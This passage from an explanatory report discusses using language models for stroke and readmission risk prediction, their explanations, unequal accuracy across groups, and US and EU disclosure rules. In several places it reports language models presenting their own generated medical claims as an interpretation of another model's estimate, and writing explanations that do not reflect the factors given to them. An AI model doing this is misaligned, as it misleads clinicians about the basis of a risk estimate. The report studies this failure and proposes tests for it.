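If a hospital replaced Qwen-2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms would fall by almost a third, but missed cases would rise from 2% to 12%. This would happen without anyone having decided that the new balance was better. If the model were choosing who gets anticoagulants, the switch would expose fewer patients to bleeding from unnecessary treatment but leave more patients at risk of stroke untreated.

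All four models are from 2024, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering, so current models may do much better. But a hospital doesn't have to rely on better models, because ordinary software can compare a calibrated probability from any source with a threshold that doctors have chosen and written down.

### An untrained model and gaps in the record

That approach needs a good probability, and a Dutch comparison suggests that a language model with no training on patients' outcomes may not be the best source. In *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, Markus and Seinen used GPs' records of 9,109 adults newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes to predict who would develop heart failure or have a stroke within five years. Of these patients, 6.8% did. They trained LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops unhelpful factors, on three-quarters of the patients. They compared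 it with Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model that they prompted directly, without training it on outcomes.

On the remaining patients, LASSO had an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.684 for Qwen3-30B. With roughly 155 events in that group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. LASSO's probabilities were also much better calibrated, and Qwen3-30B often repeated the same few values. The test used one small language model, and the outcome combined stroke with heart failure, so it doesn't show how a leading language model of late 2026 would do on stroke alone.

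Missing data can also affect an estimate. The prompt listed only the conditions and drugs that a GP had recorded in the past year, so it would omit atrial fibrillation diagnosed three years earlier and not entered since, just as if the patient had never had it. LASSO used the same incomplete records, but it had learned from them what usually happened to patients with such gaps. The language model had learned mostly from text in which a condition missing from a list may well mean that the patient doesn't have it.

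Every item in CHA₂DS₂-VA adds points, and a missing fact adds none, so gaps in the record can only lower the score. Any treatment mistakes that result are failures to treat. Software could guard against this by distinguishing "not recorded" from "no". Mr Hale's doctor might then see a score of 2, or 4 if a spell of weakness last spring was a mini-stroke, and know to ask him about it.

### A language model that calls the score

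Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, built a system in which software calculates the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke risk score and the language model never estimates the risk itself. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o access to this software, the paper that introduced the score, and the British guideline on atrial fibrillation.

If a doctor asks for a patient's stroke risk, the model chooses the score calculator, enters the patient's details and uses the result to write a reply. If the doctor then asks what to do about a score of 2, the model looks in the guideline. A "source" view shows which tool or document the model used and what it entered.

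The researchers wrote 106 questions about stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, such as how doctors should use the score and what a particular patient's risk is. The system answered 104 correctly (98%), while the same model without tools answered 79 (75%). In one of its two errors, the system left out the exact cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, which would matter in practice.

The model did fairly well alone because CHA₂DS₂-VASc is simple and common in its training text. The tools helped more with QRISK3, a more complicated British score for cardiovascular disease. GPT-4 answered 56 of 127 QRISK3 questions correctly alone and 126 with the tools. Thirty of those questions required a risk figure, the reasons for it or the effect of changing a factor, and GPT-4 could not answer any of them without the calculator.

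With this design, the same inputs always give the same score, and researchers have tested that score on large groups of patients. A doctor can also recalculate it by hand in a few seconds. Imrie and colleagues found no invented facts in the system's answers, but they acknowledge that it could still produce some, that they didn't test badly posed questions, and that clinicians have yet to try the system.

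The inputs can still be wrong. If the model records that Mr Hale does not have high blood pressure, his score will be wrong even though the calculator works correctly. A doctor who opened the source view and remembered his tablets would see the mistake. The documents can also be out of date. GPT-4 without tools kept giving an age range for QRISK3 that the British guideline had changed in May 2023, and the system would make the same mistake if nobody replaced its copy of the guideline. A hospital that adopts the European score would have to change the calculator and the documents together.

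The system can also recalculate a patient's risk after changing one fact. In one of the paper's examples, it gives a patient's QRISK3 risk with normal blood pressure, which the researchers say helps doctor and patient understand the potential impact of such a change. This recalculation does not forecast the effect of treatment. For example, removing high blood pressure lowers Mr Hale's CHA₂DS₂-VA score from 2 to 1, but blood pressure tablets would leave it at 2 because patients who take them keep the point.

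### Prose written from factor contributions

Other systems use the language model after the prediction, to explain in words how much each factor contributed. *AI-XAI-LLM* (2026) describes one for stroke, in which a conventional model predicts the risk, an explanation method picks out the main factors, and a language model turns them into a narrative for clinicians. The paper's abstract credits this approach with "fostering trust" but gives no figures. Two hospital studies from 2026 use the same design for other outcomes and give more detail.

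| Study | What the prediction model estimates | What the language model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-XAI-LLM* | Stroke | Main factors behind the prediction | A narrative for clinicians |
| Yeh and colleagues | Death in intensive care | Patient data, risk and SHAP values | Interpretation, tests, treatment and follow-up |
| Wang and colleagues | Poor pain control after abdominal surgery | Patient data, risk and contributions | An explanation of the prediction |

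Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, tested whether the language model needs the prediction. GPT-4o wrote reports on 120 intensive care patients, given three styles of prompt and three amounts of information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each report out of 100 for qualities such as precision and completeness. On an earlier set of 90 reports, its scores had agreed closely with those of clinicians.

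| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-step conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

In the bottom row, GPT-4o scored 88.6 without seeing the risk estimate or the factors behind it, only 1.2 points less than when it had both. A high score is therefore very weak evidence that a report explains the model's risk estimate. GPT-4o could write a good report from its own medical knowledge and the patient's data, and a reader would have trouble distinguishing it from one based on the estimate.

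In a comparison of eight language models, GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 96.0. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini listed the same main factors, but GPT-5 mini added possible causes and disease mechanisms, which SHAP values do not contain. These additions may be medically sound, but they are claims about the patient that GPT-5 mini generated itself and presented as an interpretation of another model's estimate.

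The contributions may also be flawed before the language model receives them. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, studied 197 patients and got AUROCs from 0.707 to 0.798 with ten prediction methods. To measure a factor's contribution, they replaced its value with another patient's and recorded the change in the estimate. But their factors included pain scores at four and eight hours, as well as the average of the two scores and the difference between them. Replacing the four-hour score leaves much of the same information in the average and the difference, so its contribution may look too small, and a language model can report that figure as confidently as a correct one.

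For Mr Hale, the list would be one point for his age and one for high blood pressure. A language model might write, "Years of high blood pressure have damaged his heart, and bringing it under control will lower his stroke risk." His score contains no information about heart damage or the effect of treatment. The sentence also wrongly implies that his blood pressure is uncontrolled.

A hospital could test for this by reversing the sign of one factor's contribution before passing the list to the language model. If the model still describes that factor as raising the risk, it is writing from its medical knowledge instead of the list. For a short score, a fixed template would be safer, such as "Score 2: age 65 to 74 (1 point), high blood pressure (1 point)."

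### Models that need no separate explanation

CHA₂DS₂-VA is interpretable by design, because the list of points is the whole calculation. The case for such models is strongest when complex ones predict no better. *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race* (Hong, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) compared three existing formulas with two new machine-learning models on 62,482 Americans aged 45 or over who had never had a stroke. The formulas had C-indexes of 0.72 to 0.73 for strokes within ten years, and the machine-learning models were not significantly better. Pencina told Medical Xpress (2023) that "complex math does not help" with simple data like these.

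Very short scores lose some accuracy. Gouda, Harrington and colleagues, in *Predictors of ischemic stroke and major bleeding among patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied 214,749 US patients. CHA₂DS₂-VASc alone had a C-index of 0.64 to 0.69. Adding information that hospitals routinely record raised it to between 0.74 and 0.76 for patients not taking an anticoagulant. The larger model is still a regression whose weights people can read, so a more accurate score doesn't have to be opaque.

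Generalised additive models fall between points scores and neural networks in complexity. They add up one curve per factor, as in the intensive care model whose curves Hegselmann's team reviewed. *GSM* (2025) uses one to assess stroke risk and combines it with SHAP. In a purely additive model, each curve already shows what its factor contributes, so SHAP mainly changes how the result looks.

The main objection to these models is that they need named fields, while some of the most useful facts are only in notes. Mr Hale's GP may have written that for ten minutes last spring he couldn't hold a cup. If this was a mini-stroke, it adds two points to his stroke score, but a formula that uses only diagnosis codes would miss it. The best prompted models predicted readmission better from notes than from tables, so leaving out notes could make stroke estimates worse too.

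That is a good reason to have a language model read the notes, but a weaker reason to let it produce the probability. The model could show the doctor the sentence about the cup, the doctor could decide whether it describes a mini-stroke, and the formula could use that answer. This keeps the calculation readable and gives the doctor one specific fact to check. It doesn't help with relevant information that fits no item in the score, such as a general impression of frailty spread over several notes. To justify an opaque model, a hospital would need to show that such information improves stroke predictions enough to improve treatment.

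### Unequal accuracy across groups

A readable formula can still work worse for some patients than for others. All three existing formulas that Hong and colleagues tested ranked stroke risk less accurately among Black people than among White people.

| Group | C-index |
|---|---|
| White women | 0.76 |
| Black women | 0.69 |
| White men | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Black men | 0.64 to 0.66 |

They also ranked risk more accurately among people under 60 than among older people, and the new machine-learning models did not remove the racial gap. Calibration varied by formula. Across the whole sample, 74 strokes occurred for every 100 that the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted, compared with 105 for every 100 predicted by a formula based on self-reported health. The C-indexes don't show whether a formula overestimates or underestimates risk in a particular group, so a hospital has to check calibration in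 each group.

These people were from the general population, and most would not have had atrial fibrillation. Among 460,417 Medicare patients who did have it, adding a term for Black ethnicity to CHA₂DS₂-VASc improved its predictions, according to Healio's *Addition of black ethnicity to CHA2DS2-VASc score improves stroke prediction* (2016). Gouda and colleagues also found that race was associated with stroke after accounting for other factors. Out-of-date scores may add to the problem, because Healio reports that African American patients' scores were 44% more likely to rise over time than White patients'.

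Adding race to a score is controversial, as the kidney equation showed, because race can stand in for unmeasured differences in care or living conditions. *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction* (Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that used race, one that left it out, and one constrained to make more similar predictions for Black and White people. The constraint improved ranking across the two groups but made the probabilities less accurate within each group. The model without race fell between the other two.

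The researchers conclude that the choice should depend on how doctors will use the estimate. For anticoagulants, accuracy within each group probably matters more than ranking across groups, because the decision depends on whether a patient's risk is above a fixed threshold. If a Black man's true risk is 1.2% a year and the model gives 0.5%, he may go without a drug that would help him, even if the model ranks him correctly against everyone else. His list of factors would not reveal the error, because every fact in it could be right.

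## What US and EU rules require clinicians to be shown

Three sets of rules affect what clinicians see: US medical device law, the US certification programme for health records software, and the EU's AI Act. No US or EU rule requires a hospital to show its staff a list of factors for each patient's risk estimate.

Suppose Mrs Doyle's nurse sees a 35% risk of readmission and eight weighted factors that a language model drew from the discharge summary, as PRISM does. She could be looking at either of two kinds of list, which look the same on her screen. In a summed list, the 35% is the sum of the factors and a base rate. In an attached list, the model gives the 35% directly and a separate step produces the factors.

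### The US exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* set out the statute's four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

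| Condition | Readmission estimate from a note |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices | Met, because the input is text |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Probably met |
| Gives a health professional recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease | Unclear |
| Is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations | Depends on the list |

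It is unclear whether the software meets the third condition, because a 35% risk estimate is not a recommendation and readmission is not a disease. Advice to send a nurse to check Mrs Doyle's heart failure tablets would fit better. The same part of the law also exempts software for the administrative support of a health facility, including population health management. If a hospital used the estimates only to plan how many visiting nurses to employ, the software could probably qualify for this exemption, which does not require anyone to be able to review the basis for the estimates.

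The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded risk scores for a specific disease from the exemption. That exclusion would have applied more clearly to a stroke estimate than to a readmission estimate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics accused the agency of adding conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. The 2026 version supersedes the 2022 guidance, so the old statement about risk scores no longer settles whether they are exempt. The FDA also says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

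Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI innovation. A language model's estimate therefore has to meet the same conditions as a points score such as CHA₂DS₂-VA. The points score meets the fourth condition much more easily, because a doctor can redo the whole calculation by hand.

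### Whether eight factors are a "basis"

The fourth condition, as Covington quotes it, is that the software lets the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations". The recommendations must also not be intended as the main grounds for the professional's decision about an individual patient.

If "basis" means how the software arrived at its output, the summed list could qualify, provided the nurse can also see the base rate and the passage in the note behind each factor. She needs the base rate to redo the sum and the passages to check whether the model summarised the note correctly. The attached list would not qualify, because the model may have reached 35% for other reasons.

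"Basis" could also mean the medical grounds for the advice. In that case either list might be enough, since the nurse can compare the eight facts with the note and form her own view. The first reading seems closer to the statute's wording, which refers to the basis for the software's own recommendations, not to any good reasons for the same advice. But the statute does not define the term or include a test of faithfulness. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA now expects developers who want the exemption to provide clear, accessible documentation, though good documentation of a model is not evidence that these eight factors produced this patient's estimate.

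The condition also concerns the software's intended use, so the exemption does not end just because nurses on a busy ward accept its estimates without reading the list.

Software that fails the test counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and works. The exemption gives developers a reason to add an explanation, because a reviewable basis can spare them from producing that evidence for the agency. This incentive is nearly the opposite of Ghassemi and colleagues' advice to rely on testing.

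### The US "model card" rule, in its last weeks

A different US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the standards for certified electronic records systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

A 2024 rule called HTI-1 added requirements for predictive tools. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the rule's definition, which covers technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce outputs, such as predictions, that support decisions. A tool that estimates readmission risk fits this definition. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says language models will probably count too, if a certified developer supplies them for decision support.

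Since January 2025, developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users of each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built the tool, who funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information must be in plain language, on the screen or behind a link, and must cover any use of demographic data or social circumstances.

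All of this information describes the model rather than the individual patient. The nurse could learn that the tool uses social circumstances, but not that living alone raised Mrs Doyle's estimate. A list of eight factors would do nothing to satisfy the rule, whether the factors were summed to produce the estimate or the list was simply attached to it. A tool that gave no reasons could comply if its documentation were complete, because the rule requires information, including performance figures that a factor list lacks, and does not require faithful explanations.

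The ONC rule also leaves out many tools. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a developer is responsible for the predictive tools it supplies as part of its product, including another company's tools if the developer has explicitly offered them. A model that a hospital builds for itself, as NYU did with NYUTron, would presumably fall outside the rule even if the model's results appeared in a certified records system.

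ONC has now withdrawn the requirement through a rule called HTI-5, which it proposed in December 2025 and finalised in October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's main effective date as December 28, 2026, so the source attributes were still formally required at the start of that month. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display them or meet the related requirements on managing each tool's risks. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back from the proposal, but it still removes the source attributes.

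According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. At the proposal stage, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

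The claim about clinicians is believable and fits Mingels and Penders' interviews, but somebody at the hospital still needs the figures. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters argued the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

FDA oversight leaves a gap, because a tool can be exempt from device law if a clinician can review its basis. For such a tool, the nondiscrimination rule is the main federal protection left. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A list of the factors behind a prediction would help with this if it included "age 79", but not if the model had inferred the patient's race from the wording of the note and the list omitted it.

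A hospital can still require the 31 attributes in its purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic suggests. It could also require information that HTI-1 never did, such as how far the estimate moves when each listed factor is deleted from a few hundred test notes.

### The EU AI Act: duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Whether software that estimates readmission risk is a medical device depends largely on its stated purpose. EU device law covers software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease, so it would probably cover a tool sold to guide a heart failure patient's care after discharge, but not one sold for planning bed numbers.

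The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The regulation's stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies meant to assess compliance. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

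| Duty | Who gets the information | Start date for a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | The hospital | August 2, 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Staff who oversee the system | August 2, 2028 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The affected person | None, unless the use is also in Annex III |

In December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 13 or 14. Hospitals already have a duty regarding their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus weakened it. The original text required hospitals to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, whereas they must now take measures to support it.

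Article 13 will require developers to make a system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". The eight factors would therefore be one useful feature, but they could not replace the other required information, such as accuracy figures for patients like Mrs Doyle.

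Article 13 does not explicitly require faithfulness, but it does require the instructions to be correct. If the instructions described an attached list as the reasons for the estimate, and tests showed that removing those factors left the estimate at 35%, the developer would have trouble defending that description. The same description would be accurate for a summed list.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A list could help Mrs Doyle's nurse interpret the 35%, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because clinicians in experiments often followed wrong advice that came with an explanation. A developer would get better evidence by testing whether nurses using the display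 reject planted errors.

### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles patients, not clinicians, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect the patient in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so a decision isn't covered just because the AI system is a medical device.

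That annex has two entries on healthcare, one for emergency patient triage and one for public authorities' assessment of who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. An estimate that only informs a ward's discharge planning probably falls under neither. If a public health service used the estimate to decide who qualified for a home nurse, the second entry could apply.

Suppose that service refused Mrs Doyle a nurse because her estimate was 28% and the cut-off was 30%. An explanation of the main elements would have to mention the estimate and the cut-off. It might not have to include the eight factors, but they would help her, because she could see "a nurse will visit" on the list and say that it was wrong. Article 86 itself has not been postponed, but the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk have, so patients are unlikely to be able to use the right before December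 2027.

EU data protection law comes closer to requiring faithful explanations, and it already applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An attached list that did not reflect how the model reached 28% would not meet that requirement. The right covers only automated decisions, which can include those where an organisation draws strongly on a score that someone else produced. It would probably not apply if the nurse read the note, weighed the estimate and decided for herself.

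### What could still change in Europe

The 2028 duties may never apply to medical software in their present form. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission can limit specific requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission's earlier *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) goes further. It would revise the medical device rules and move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of regulated products. Products in that section follow their own sector's law and are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act.

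Medical devices were still in Section A when the Omnibus became law in July 2026. If the EU adopts the proposal to move them out, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to a readmission tool sold as a medical device. What its developer must show a nurse will then depend on how much of those articles the EU writes into device law.
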